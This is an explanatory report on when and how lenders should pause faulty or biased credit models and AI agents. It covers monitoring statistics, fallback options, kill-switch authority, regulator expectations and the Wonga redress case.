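Replacing a biased model with people may not make decisions fairer. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States paid over $450 million a year in extra interest compared with other borrowers of equivalent risk. The gap was similar at online "fintech" lenders and other lenders for mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller at fintech lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

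Discrimination may differ between approvals and prices. In an earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that lenders rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination, and that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. The published results on price are safer to rely on. Neither version cleanly compares people with algorithms, because traditional mortgage lenders also automate much of their underwriting.

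A lender that pauses its model over an outcome gap should also measure the gap in its underwriters' decisions. Otherwise, it may fall back to a process with a gap of unknown size. If the lender has records of past manual decisions, it can measure this gap before any pause.

### Do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

During a partial pause, reviewers often still see the model's score or its reasons. This is risky because automation bias can lead them to defer to the model. If a reviewer agrees with the model nearly every time, the firm pays for manual review but gets little of its protection.

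Firms often assume that reviewers will do better if they understand how the model works. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on 8,860 British adults in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the FCA. Each participant judged five credit decisions made by a simple algorithm, three of which were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant. In another, it had looked only at debts sent to collectors and ignored a £180,000 income. In the third, it had ignored a £280,000 income.

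The researchers randomly assigned participants different explanations. One group saw the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. Another group's list included only the factors the algorithm considered, but this group also learned each factor's importance and saw the exact rule behind the decision.

| Decision | Judged correctly with the data explanation | Judged correctly with factors and rule |
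|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 96% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 94% |
| Refusal based on incorrect data | 92% | 92% |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 31% |

Seeing the algorithm's rule made participants worse at noticing that the rule was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that they may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule, not whether the rule made sense. The additional information may also have made the mistakes harder to see. Participants who saw the rule were still more likely to say they felt confident about challenging a wrong decision.

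The participants were ordinary people imagining themselves as applicants, so the percentages don't apply directly to underwriters. In some respects, their task was easier than an underwriter's. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers. Most of the decisions they saw had gone against the applicant, rightly or wrongly, and all the facts were on one page. An underwriter has more training, but also a long queue and less reason to expect a mistake in any one file.

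The experiment suggests that reviewers who have the applicant's own documents will probably notice when a feed has delivered incorrect data, but are much less likely to notice a fault in the model's logic from the model's own explanation. The firm should therefore have them decide from the application and the documents before they see any score. According to Khoei, American car lenders already do part of this, since the analysts who review referred applications don't see all the factors the automated system used.

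The firm can also measure how well manual review works by adding cases with known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch only half of them, the firm shouldn't treat manual review as a safeguard against that kind of error.

### Ten thousand cases and sixty reviewers

Even good reviewers can't take over a large system's whole caseload. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and has 60 reviewers who each handle 30, at about 16 minutes per case over an eight-hour day. Together they decide 1,800 cases a day, which leaves 8,200 undecided, and after five days the backlog is 41,000.

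Now suppose a rule set settles 70% of the applications. That leaves 3,000 a day for the reviewers, who decide 1,800. This is better, but the backlog still grows by 1,200 a day and reaches 6,000 after five days.

| | Decided by rules | Decided by reviewers | Undecided after one day | Undecided after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review only | 0 | 1,800 | 8,200 | 41,000 |
| Rules and manual review | 7,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 6,000 |

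To clear the queue each day, the lender would need either 40 more reviewers or rules that settle 82% of the applications. It could also ask each reviewer to handle 50 cases a day instead of 30, but that would leave less than ten minutes per case, and tired reviewers are more likely to accept whatever the file suggests. Even 30 is probably optimistic, because the rules settle the easy applications and leave the hard ones to reviewers. At the 12 cases a day assumed earlier for the smaller lender, the 60 reviewers would decide only 720 a day.

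Hiring more reviewers quickly is unlikely to work. Khoei found that car lenders already using both automated and human underwriting reduced their automated share by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones need training. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to turn to. She also cites Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), who found that online small-business lenders cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 when their models became unreliable, leaving some customers without loans.

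A high settlement rate also doesn't show how many applicants the rules refuse. The lender in the earlier examples approves 60% of its applicants, so rules that settle 70% must refuse some of them. If the rules approve 5,000 people a day and refuse 2,000, nobody has looked at those 2,000 refusals, and they come from a system chosen because the usual one failed. The rules should refuse only on firm grounds, such as an income too low to cover the repayments, and reviewers should check a random sample of the refusals every day.

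Narrowing the pause usually helps more than adding staff. If the fault affects only one state, which supplies 15% of applications, the reviewers have 1,500 cases and can decide them all within the day. A lender that can identify the affected applications may not need the rules.

When a queue forms, the lender should ask applicants how soon they need the money and order the queue by that and by notice deadlines. Otherwise, the profitable applicants would tend to come first. Consumer Reports also recommends that customers keep access to core account functions without going through the failed AI system, and that the firm promptly tell them which functions are affected and how to get help. This matters most for critical services such as handling account lockouts and fraud reports, for which Consumer Reports wants direct and immediately responsive human supervision.

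### Which fallback for which fault?

The lender must choose its fallbacks before a fault occurs, since it needs time to test and rehearse them. It also needs a second choice, because the fault may have damaged the first. While a fallback is in use, the lender can cap loan sizes to limit the effect of mistakes, and it should label every decision made this way so it can find and review them later.

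| Trigger | Fallback | If that isn't available | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance too old for an automatic transfer | Skip the transfer | Ask the customer to approve it | Transferring on an estimated balance |
| Stale or missing feed for loan decisions | Tested version of the model without that feed | Scorecard using the applicant's own documents | The same model with typical values filled in |
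| Faulty software update | Previous version, if its inputs still work | Scorecard | A hurried rewrite of the update |
| A law or supplier has changed what an input means | Manual review of affected customers | Tested version without the input | Previous version |
| Sudden economic shock | Recently adjusted scorecard, with manual review of the riskier cases | Smaller and shorter loans | Previous version, or a model trained on the same old data |
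| Unexplained outcome gap in one segment | Manual review of refusals, without the model's score | Scorecard tested for the same gap | A copy trained on the model's past decisions |
| Prohibited trait among the inputs | Tested version without it or its close stand-ins | Scorecard checked for prohibited inputs | Any earlier version that used the trait |
| Vulnerability raises the margin | Standard price, or a cap on the personal one | Defer price increases | Refusing to serve vulnerable customers |
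| Decisions that the firm can't reconstruct | Scorecard with full records | Manual review with written reasons | Manual review without records |
| Supplier changes or withdraws a model | Earlier release, if still available and tested | Scorecard or another tested model | The supplier's new release, untested |
| Fraud model unavailable | Second model tested in shadow | Fixed limits by amount and type of payment | Manual review of every payment, or declining them all |

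## How strong must the evidence be before a pause?

How much evidence a lender needs before a pause depends on how much harm a needless pause would do compared with a missed fault, and so largely on how good the lender's fallback is.

### Stopping a sound model, or leaving a faulty one running

Stopping a sound model harms customers whom the fallback wrongly refuses or keeps waiting, and the lender pays for extra staff and loses business. When a lender leaves a faulty model running, most of the harm falls on customers who are refused, overcharged or lent too much. The lender may lose little, and it gains if the fault is an overcharge. False alarms therefore tend to look worse in a lender's accounts than missed faults.

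Suppose we count as a harmful error any decision that the lender would have to put right if a customer challenged it. A sound model makes such errors in 2% of cases, a faulty one in 8%, and the fallback in 3%. An error does $2,000 of harm on average, and the fallback costs $20 more per case than the model, which is 1% of the harm from one error. With 1,000 applications a day, the daily losses, measured in errors, are:

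| | Model decides | Fallback decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sound | 20 | 30, plus 10 for the extra cost |
| Model is faulty | 80 | 30, plus 10 for the extra cost |

A needless pause does as much harm as 20 errors a day, while a missed fault does as much as 40. Because a missed fault is twice as harmful, the lender should pause once the probability of a fault exceeds one third (odds of 1 to 2).

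### The break-even rule

The same reasoning works for any set of rates. Let p0 be the model's rate of harmful errors when it is sound and p1 its rate when it is faulty. Let pf be the fallback's rate, c its extra cost per case as a share of the harm from one error, and q the probability of a fault. The expected loss per case is:

- if the model keeps deciding: q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0
- if the fallback decides: pf + c

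Pausing pays when the first is larger than the second, which is when:

q > (c + pf − p0) ÷ (p1 − p0)

With the figures above, the threshold is (1% + 3% − 2%) ÷ (8% − 2%), or one third. If the fallback costs an extra $100 per case, c is 5% and the threshold rises to 100%. A full pause is then never the better option, because the two options would only be equal even if the fault were certain.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the lender counts. Suppose an average error causes $2,000 of harm, of which the lender bears $400 and its customers bear the rest. If the lender counts only its own losses, the $20 fallback costs 5% of that $400, and by this calculation the lender should never pause. Once it includes its customers' losses, the threshold for pausing is one third.

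A worse fallback raises the threshold too. If the fallback's error rate is 5% rather than 3%, the lender needs a two-thirds probability of a fault before pausing. A lender that has never tested its fallback doesn't know pf and can't work out the threshold.

Restricting the model's use can be worth the cost when a full pause isn't. Suppose the fallback costs $100 per case and the suspected fault affects only a fifth of applications. For the overall error rate to reach 8%, the faulty model would have to make errors in 32% of the affected applications. The threshold for pausing only those applications is (5% + 3% − 2%) ÷ (32% − 2%), or 20%.

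To use the rule, the lender must estimate the probability of a fault. Suppose a model is faulty in 20 weeks out of 1,000, and a weekly test catches 80% of faults but gives a false alarm in 5% of sound weeks. The test will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so after an alarm the probability of a fault is 16 ÷ 65, or about 25%. That isn't enough for a full pause in the first example. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 84%. Two tests that read the same broken feed are not independent, though, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

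### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If a faulty model's additional errors are mostly large loans that people can't repay, while the fallback's are mostly short delays, the lender should give more weight to the faulty model's errors. Doubling their weight lowers the first threshold from 33% to 14%.

It also treats legal duties as costs that a lender may choose to pay. For example, once the EU's duty to suspend applies, a suspicion strong enough to trigger it might fall well below the break-even probability.

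Irreversible losses are another reason to stop early. The fallback can cause them too, so the lender has to compare which losses it could reverse under each option.

Finally, the rule compares one ordinary day with another, but the cost of the fallback rises every day if underwriters can't keep up and a queue forms. The estimate of p1 is also partly a guess, since nobody knows how bad a fault is before finding it. A lender can at least calculate the threshold for both a mild and a severe fault and see whether its decision changes.

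### Why weekly checks mislead

Analysts often treat a result as significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That gives a sound model a 95% chance of passing a single test. If the lender runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93, or 93%

One measure produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. A lender that tests ten measures every week can expect about 26 a year, and staff who have already investigated 20 false alarms will probably be slower to investigate the next alarm.

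The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each weekly test gives a false alarm only 0.1% of the time. But the stricter test misses more faults. A fault that moves the weekly figure by two standard errors sets off the ordinary test in about 64% of weeks, but the stricter one in only about 14%.

The 93% figure assumes that each test uses new data. Many lenders instead add each week's results to the old ones and retest the total, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with repeated testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that anyone who keeps checking a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong) is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

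A monitoring system can also give false alarms and miss the real fault. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), tests on 22 inputs at every step raised occasional alerts from the start, but these were unrelated to how much the data had changed. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without reliable warning. The simulation concerned mental health, but the stability index has the same two weaknesses in lending.

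### Testing by betting

Statisticians have developed tests that a firm can check as often as it likes. These tests work like a series of bets by a gambler who suspects that the model is faulty. She starts with $1 of play money, and before staff check each decision, she bets that they will find a harmful error. Her odds are fair if the model makes such errors in 2% of cases. If it does, she can't expect to make money, however she bets and whenever she stops, and her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. If she reaches $20, either the model errs in more than 2% of cases or she has been very lucky.

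In symbols, each checked decision changes her money W as follows:

new W = old W × (1 + λ × (X − p0))

X is 1 if the decision was a harmful error and 0 if it wasn't, and λ sets the size of her bet. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a test of this form for AI safety filters. The test raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, so a 5% limit means stopping at $20. She must choose each bet using only past results, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) explains, because she would always win if she could see the result first.

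For a lender worried about an error rate of 8%, a good value of λ is about 3.06. Each error multiplies her money by 4, and each correct decision by 0.94. At an error rate of 2%, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If staff find three errors in the first 15 decisions, her $1 becomes about $30 and the alarm goes off. If the model has been faulty from the start, the alarm goes off after about 70 checked decisions on average.

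This simple version reacts slowly if the fault develops later. After 1,000 decisions by a sound model, the gambler has almost nothing left, and she would need more than 700 further decisions by a faulty model to reach $20. One solution is to divide the original $1 into 52 equal stakes and start betting with a new one each week. The stakes still total $1, so the 5% limit covers the whole year. A stake that starts when the fault does must grow much more than before, but it can still trigger the alarm after about 145 checked decisions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a study of how to monitor risk models, also uses restarts.

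None of this helps if the lender doesn't know which decisions were errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for outcomes at 12–36 months for loans, compared with 30–180 days for fraud. A lender can get faster results by having underwriters redo a random sample of decisions from the original documents. If they check 50 a day, 145 checks take about three days. In that time, the faulty model decides 2,900 applications and harms about 175 more people than a sound one would. If they check ten a day, the checks take about two weeks and the number of additional people harmed rises to about 870. This method catches only errors that an underwriter can recognise.

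### A simulation of small and large faults

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated what happens when a firm withdraws a system because a sequential test has raised an alarm. He generated 2,000 streams of 2,000 cases. In each stream the system failed in 2% of the first 1,000 cases. After that the failure rate rose to 8% for a small fault or 20% for a large one. The fallback failed in 1% of cases, and the test had a 5% limit on false alarms.

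| | Small fault | Large fault |
|---|---|---|
| Streams in which the test raised an alarm | 45% | 100% |
| Average delay before the alarm | 490 cases | 55 cases |
| Average failures if the system stayed in use | 100.2 | 219.9 |
| Average failures if the fallback took over at the alarm | 84.1 | 40.6 |
| Extra cost per case at which withdrawing stopped paying | About 7% of one failure | About 19% of one failure |

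The test worked much better for the large fault than for the small one. For the large fault, replacing the system immediately would have prevented an average of 190 failures, and withdrawing it at the alarm prevented 179. For the small fault, withdrawing it at the alarm prevented 16 of a possible 70. The test usually missed the small fault in the 1,000 remaining cases, and when it did raise an alarm, about half of those cases had already gone through.

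The break-even costs follow from the failure rates. When a fault is certain, the fallback is worth using only if its extra cost per case is less than p1 − pf, which is 7% (8% − 1%) for the small fault and 19% (20% − 1%) for the large one. The simulation therefore couldn't have produced very different break-even costs, but it does show how much of the possible benefit is lost when the alarm is late.

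The simulations used synthetic cases rather than loans, and deVadoss acknowledges that they aren't an independent test of his theory. He left out delays in learning the outcomes and mistakes in judging them, both serious problems in lending. For a lender that decides 1,000 applications a day around the clock, a delay of 55 cases would last about an hour and a half. If the lender had to wait for defaults, the alarm could come a year or more later.

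His results also point to a problem with counting only a model's failures. Withdrawing the system was an improvement by that measure for both faults, however much the fallback cost. A regulator that sees only incident reports could therefore push firms to pause too readily, while a firm that considers only its own profits will tend to pause too late.

A good overall error rate can also hide a fault that affects a small group. deVadoss calculated how often an audit would pass a system that fails in 15% of cases for 1% of customers and in 2% of cases for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases, meant to check that the failure rate is below 5%, would pass it 85% of the time. The auditor would need 312 cases from that 1% of customers to have a good chance of showing that an acceptable system meets the limit for them. Getting that many by random sampling would mean drawing 31,200 cases. A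 lender can avoid most of that work by sampling the small group more heavily.

### Hard and statistical triggers

A hard trigger is a condition that the lender can confirm directly, without estimating a probability, such as a price above a legal cap, a prohibited trait among the model's inputs or a data feed past its maximum age. If the law caps interest at 36% and the model offers someone 38%, that one offer is enough to stop all offers above the cap, whatever the cost, because the lender has no right to make them.

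A dead feed is a hard trigger for a different reason. It may raise the error rate to 40% rather than 8%, so even with the $100 fallback the break-even probability is only about 16%, and an expired timestamp makes the fault almost certain. The computer's clock could be wrong, but the lender can check that after pausing decisions.

A statistical trigger is a measurement that could have arisen by chance, such as a high stability index, a run of early missed payments or the 8-point approval gap described earlier. The lender should set separate thresholds for alerting, restricting and pausing. Weak evidence is enough for an alert, which takes an analyst's time, but a full pause needs much stronger evidence.

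The lender can use the same betting test result for all three thresholds. If the probability of a fault starts at 2%, the odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by the gambler's money gives the new odds, because λ was chosen so that the money measures how much better an 8% error rate fits the results than a 2% rate does.

| Gambler's money | Probability of a fault | Chance that a sound model ever reaches this level | Response |
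|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 9% | At most 20% | Alert an analyst, who checks the data |
| $10 | 17% | At most 10% | Restrict the model; underwriters review refusals in the most affected segment |
| $25 | 34% | At most 4% | Pause the model and use the fallback |

Only the $25 level comes from the break-even rule, using the $20 fallback. The other two are judgements that a lender could reasonably change. The table also shows that a 5% limit on false alarms doesn't make an alarm 95% likely to be right. At $20, the probability of a fault would be only 29%, because most models were sound to begin with.

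The lender also has to decide how large a change matters. With enough data, a test will detect a rise in errors from 2% to 2.1%, which wouldn't justify a pause. Solozobov warns that harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a tolerance margin to avoid this. Suppose the lender is confident that the original error rate was no higher than 2.3%, and it tolerates another two percentage points. The alarm goes off only when the lender is confident that the average rate since monitoring began is above 4.3%. That average changes slowly after a long period without faults, so the lender may need to restart it regularly.

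### Who sets the tolerance?

A model's developers can calculate these thresholds, but they shouldn't decide how much harm the firm will accept. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) leaves that decision to the board, whose statement of acceptable model risk should include "thresholds for acceptable model performance and tolerance for errors". Banks should also have clear guidelines for setting the maximum deviation they will tolerate in material models, and controls, such as alternative models, for when performance crosses a defined threshold. They should consider restricting a model even when a significant breach is likely rather than proven.

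Many banks seem not to set numerical limits for their AI models. The PRA (2025) discussed AI models with 21 firms at two meetings in October 2025. Carl Ireland (2025), in *The PRA’s AI roundtable*, reports that the regulator found that boards often approved AI models without clear limits on performance or uncertainty, and in several cases without a defined risk appetite. Ireland works for Jaywing, a consultancy that sells advice on such matters.

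The regulator's own slides support a more limited claim. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) advises firms to set their risk appetite before deploying AI models and reports that firms' monitoring policies "broadly did not prescribe quantitative expectations/limits". It contains no finding about what boards had approved, though the PRA may have said more in the meetings.

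According to the slides, six-monthly checks may also be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would make about 180,000 decisions between checks. For models that deteriorate too quickly to repair, the PRA suggests fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches.

Ireland's example of a measurable limit allows a 5% increase in false fraud alerts if detection time falls by half. That is better than a promise to keep risk low, but it doesn't specify the measurement period, how sure staff must be of the increase, or what they should do if it reaches 6%. A board could also meet the PRA's expectations with limits based only on the bank's losses, since the PRA supervises banks mainly for their financial soundness. The FCA counts a clear risk appetite for AI as good practice, according to the National Law Review's *AI in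 UK Financial Services*.

A more useful tolerance would limit both kinds of error. The board of the lender in the example might decide that a fault that raises the harmful error rate to 8% should harm no more than 200 additional customers on average before the model stops. It might also accept a 4% chance per year of pausing a sound model. Staff could then calculate that they need to check about 50 decisions a day, and the board would know how much checking these limits require before it approves the model.

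## How is a pause carried out and lifted?

Suppose the lender in the earlier examples gets 40% of its applicants' incomes from one supplier of bank data. At 6:00 on a Tuesday morning, the supplier starts sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, and the model begins approving people who can't afford their loans. At 9:10 an automatic check raises an alarm because the typical income in the feed is 12 times Monday's. By then the model has decided roughly 50 applications using the wrong incomes.

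### From the alarm to the fallback

Because this is a hard trigger, the system immediately holds every loan decision that uses the feed, and an analyst confirms the fault by comparing a few records with payslips. If the alarm had been a high stability index, a named person would have had to decide whether to stop.

To decide how far the pause should extend, the analyst needs a list of everything that uses the income field, since the same wrong incomes could raise card limits overnight. If nobody can produce the list quickly, the lender should hold every decision that might use the field and release each type once staff have cleared it.

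The lender then sends the affected applications to its tested scorecard, which takes incomes from payslips. Staff should run a test application through each server to confirm that it uses the scorecard, because one may still be running the old settings.

Some applications will already be partway through when the pause starts.

| Stage of the application | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Received, not yet scored | Sends it to the fallback |
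| Scored, notice not sent | Discards the score and sends it to the fallback |
| Refusal sent | Decides again, without asking for a new application |
| Offer sent, not accepted | Checks the real income before the customer signs |
| Contract signed, money not paid | Checks the income before paying, and takes legal advice before withdrawing |
| Money paid | Treats the case as redress |

The lender should usually honour a price it has already quoted if the applicant's real income covers the repayments, whether or not the law requires it to. Suppose the wrong income figure led the lender to offer an applicant 11.9% instead of 14.9% on an $8,000 loan. Honouring the offer would cost the lender about $420 over three years, but she may have turned down another loan because of it. If she can't afford the loan at all, the lower rate won't help her much.

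The lender should tell waiting customers that it is rechecking their applications, when to expect an answer and how to reach a person. The legal deadline for notifying them keeps running during the pause.

The lender also needs a log of the pause, showing when the alarm went off, who decided what and on what evidence, and which application the model processed last. The lender should suspend routine deletion of data from the affected period, since it will need that data for redress.

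One named person should report to the supervisor. In Britain, the FCA plans to apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near-misses. The Tuesday fault would have been a near-miss if the check had caught it before any notices went out. A first report can cover just what happened, roughly how many customers it affected and what is making the decisions now. A lender that waits until it knows the cause may report weeks late.

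### Who may stop the model?

Duffus and May argue that a kill switch needs a clear owner who can take the model offline, clear conditions for doing so, and someone responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They warn that a committee tends to stall when speed matters. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect firms to be able to explain who oversees their AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable. These will often be different people, so the firm should write down which of them can stop a model without the other's approval.

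Several people may resist a pause. The head of sales will lose a day's loans, the developers trust their model and want another week of data, and the operations manager has to find the underwriters. They may be acting in good faith, because the disruption from stopping is obvious at once while the harm from the fault is still an estimate. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 27% of American banking professionals chose misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to AI safety, second only to automation bias at 34%.

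Written authority lets the person on duty stop the model without first having to persuade colleagues, who can object once it is off. The document granting that authority should name a deputy for nights and holidays and promise that nobody will be punished for a reasonable false alarm. On the figures in the previous section, each day of a needless pause does as much harm as 20 errors, so a two-hour pause does less harm than two errors. Leaving a faulty model running during a three-day argument does as much harm as 120 errors.

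A junior employee could shut down the lender by mistake. The lender can reduce this risk by having a senior manager review every stop within two hours. The stop shouldn't expire if the manager doesn't respond, because a faulty model would then restart by itself.

Sometimes a supplier controls whether an AI system can be stopped. Duffus and May advise banks to check whether their contracts let them act, and to ask for prompt notice of incidents. A lender that controls its own cut-offs can ignore a purchased score at any time, but if an outside agency uses AI to phone the lender's late-paying customers, the lender needs a contractual right to stop the calls.

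### How ready are lenders?

The Wolters Kluwer survey behind American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* doesn't support that headline. In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 people to choose the one area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. Of these, 38% chose reporting failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, which add up to the headline's 72%. Respondents had to choose exactly one area, whether their bank was well prepared or had made no preparations at all. The survey also counted people rather than banks.

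Fewer than one in six respondents chose customer remediation, which means putting things right for customers. Wolters Kluwer suggests this was because the risk felt more distant to them, not because their banks were better prepared for it. That explanation is a guess, but it is plausible because few banks have probably had to rerun thousands of decisions.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full survey. Most of the detailed findings come from those 105 and don't represent the whole sector. The survey found that firms more often had controls on data risks before deployment than ongoing monitoring afterwards. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

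Lewis Silkin adds that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans. An exit plan covers leaving a supplier, which can take months, so a firm without a tested plan may still have a good fallback it can use within hours. The finding is better evidence of how firms would cope if a supplier failed or withdrew a model than of how they would handle a biased model.

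### Rehearsals

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that an untested kill switch "isn't a control". Most organisations don't seem to practise. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations in a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, had not run exercises for AI incidents. The survey covered all sectors, so the share among lenders may be different.

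The simplest rehearsal is a meeting in which staff work through an invented fault. They might discover, for example, that the only person who can stop the model is unreachable. A technical rehearsal puts a fault into a test copy of the system and times the response. Suppose the alarm takes 40 minutes, finding someone with authority takes three hours, and the switch takes 20 minutes. At 1,000 applications a day around the clock, the model would make about 167 decisions in those four hours. Because most of the delay comes from finding someone with authority, a better contact list would help much more than faster software.

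The lender should also send some live applications to the fallback, because a test copy may lack the queues and unusual cases of the real system. This exposes customers to the fallback's mistakes, but an hour's rehearsal would involve only about 42 applications. If the fallback makes errors in 3% of cases and the model in 2%, the rehearsal would add less than half an error on average. Staff should practise switching back too, since they may otherwise lose or duplicate applications that arrive during the change.

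### Stopping an agent that moves money

A credit model produces one score at a time, but an AI agent may carry out a series of actions. Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent to borrow $8,000 and pay off three credit cards. The agent takes out the loan and pays $3,000 to the first card, and then the bank pauses it. She now owes $8,000 on the loan and $5,000 on the other two cards, while $5,000 sits in her current account. If the cards charge 24% a year, their interest costs her more than $3 a day, and a standing order could spend the money before anyone pays off the other two cards.

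Pausing an agent can also leave a payment in an unknown state if the agent has sent the instruction but not yet received confirmation. When restarted, the agent might send the same payment again. To prevent this, the bank can give each payment a unique reference and reject any second payment with the same reference.

In a safer halt, the bank first stops the agent from starting new tasks, then completes or reverses each unfinished one. It uses a simple, tested program or a member of staff for the second step, because the agent that caused the problem can't be trusted to fix it. In the example, the customer might choose between paying the other two cards and returning the $5,000 to the lender. The bank can complete or reverse tasks this way only if the agent records each step before taking it, and even then some payments can't be recalled once sent.

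A person may be too slow to order the halt. American Banker describes how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The program wasn't an AI agent, but an agent that can make payments could repeat a mistake just as quickly. Members of the AI Consortium, the Bank of England forum mentioned earlier, worried that agents might act too quickly for existing ways of escalating a problem. They suggested that "predefined circuit breakers" may be appropriate for some higher-risk uses. A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when it crosses a limit, such as 20 payments to new recipients in ten minutes.

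In November 2026 the FCA published a statement on AI agents. According to The Paypers, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must show that they understand the controls needed in real time and under stress. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's own agent. A bank that accepts these payments must be able to refuse them during a fault without blocking the customer's ordinary card payments.

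Such agents still seem rare in British finance. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% reported any with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

Evidence from software development suggests that firms may struggle to stop one AI agent without disrupting other services. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities. Revoking a shared login can disrupt every service that depends on it, so each agent should have its own login. In the financial sector, 46% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. Palo Alto Networks sells products for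 this problem, and agents that write code may be harder to trace than agents that make payments.

### Wonga, 2014

In 2014 Wonga was Britain's biggest payday lender, making small, short-term loans at high interest. According to the BBC's *Wonga, Once Hailed as Innovator, Now Charged for Predatory Lending* (2014), it used "affordability algorithms" to make lending decisions in minutes.

The FCA took over the regulation of consumer credit in April that year and asked Wonga how often it made repeat loans to the same customers. Frequent repeat loans can mean people are repaying one loan with the next. The FCA's *Wonga to make major changes to affordability criteria* reports that the figures suggested the company wasn't adequately checking whether customers could repay sustainably. On 2 October Wonga accepted a "voluntary requirement", an agreement with the regulator to change its business immediately.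 IOL notes that the agreement gave customers redress straight away and left the FCA free to keep investigating.

Wonga introduced interim lending criteria the same day and began work on a permanent system. The FCA would assess whether the interim criteria were working, and an independent expert would review the permanent system and test its outcomes. The company's new chairman said it would accept "far fewer applications", Channel 4 reported.

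So Wonga kept lending, under stricter rules. This was a reasonable fallback for a company whose fault was lending too much, though some people it now refused could probably have repaid. In its announcement, the FCA says only that the criteria "should improve customer outcomes" and mentions no earlier test on Wonga's customers. The case shows that a lender can change its rules in a day and have someone outside the company check the results, but it is weak evidence that these rules worked.

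Wonga wrote off £220 million owed by about 330,000 customers who were more than 30 days in arrears. Another 45,000, who were up to 29 days in arrears, had to repay what they had borrowed without interest or charges, and could take four months to do so. According to Choose's *Wonga writing off millions in customer debts*, customers whose loans would still have passed the new interim criteria had to keep repaying as normal. The criteria therefore also determined who got redress. If they were too lenient, Wonga would have made more bad loans and left people it had already harmed without redress.

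The two groups didn't include anyone who had already repaid an unaffordable loan, perhaps by missing rent or borrowing elsewhere. Wonga went into administration, a form of insolvency, in August 2018 after a surge of compensation claims. BBC's *Wonga's legacy of nearly 400,000 mis-sold loans* reports that the administrators received 560,982 claims by the end of August 2019 and upheld 389,621. Some of these may concern loans made after the 2014 changes, so they aren't necessarily all cases that the 2014 redress missed.

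Wonga's administrators paid only £23.1 million on agreed claims of £535.6 million, according to interactive investor's *Mis-sold Wonga customers will only get 4.3p back for every £1*, so someone owed £1,000 received £43. The Financial Ombudsman Service said the national compensation scheme for customers of failed financial firms didn't cover Wonga's customers. A lender that stops a fault early has less to repay and is more likely to be able to repay it.

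### Putting past decisions right

To provide redress, the lender first finds every decision the fault affected, including those whose customers never complained. It then reruns each one with the correct data as it stood at the time, using the repaired model or the standard an underwriter would have applied. In the Tuesday example, underwriters can review all 50 decisions by hand. With 7,000 decisions, the lender would rerun them automatically and have underwriters check a sample, plus every case close to a cut-off.

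| Mistake | What the lender can do | What it may be unable to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Price too high | Refund the difference with interest and lower the rate | A bill the customer couldn't pay |
| Wrong refusal | Offer the loan on the original terms, or pay the extra cost of a dearer one | A car or home that someone else bought |
| Unaffordable loan | Cancel interest and charges; reduce or write off the debt if necessary | Months of hardship |
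| Limit cut by mistake | Restore it and refund any fees | A payment that failed at the till |
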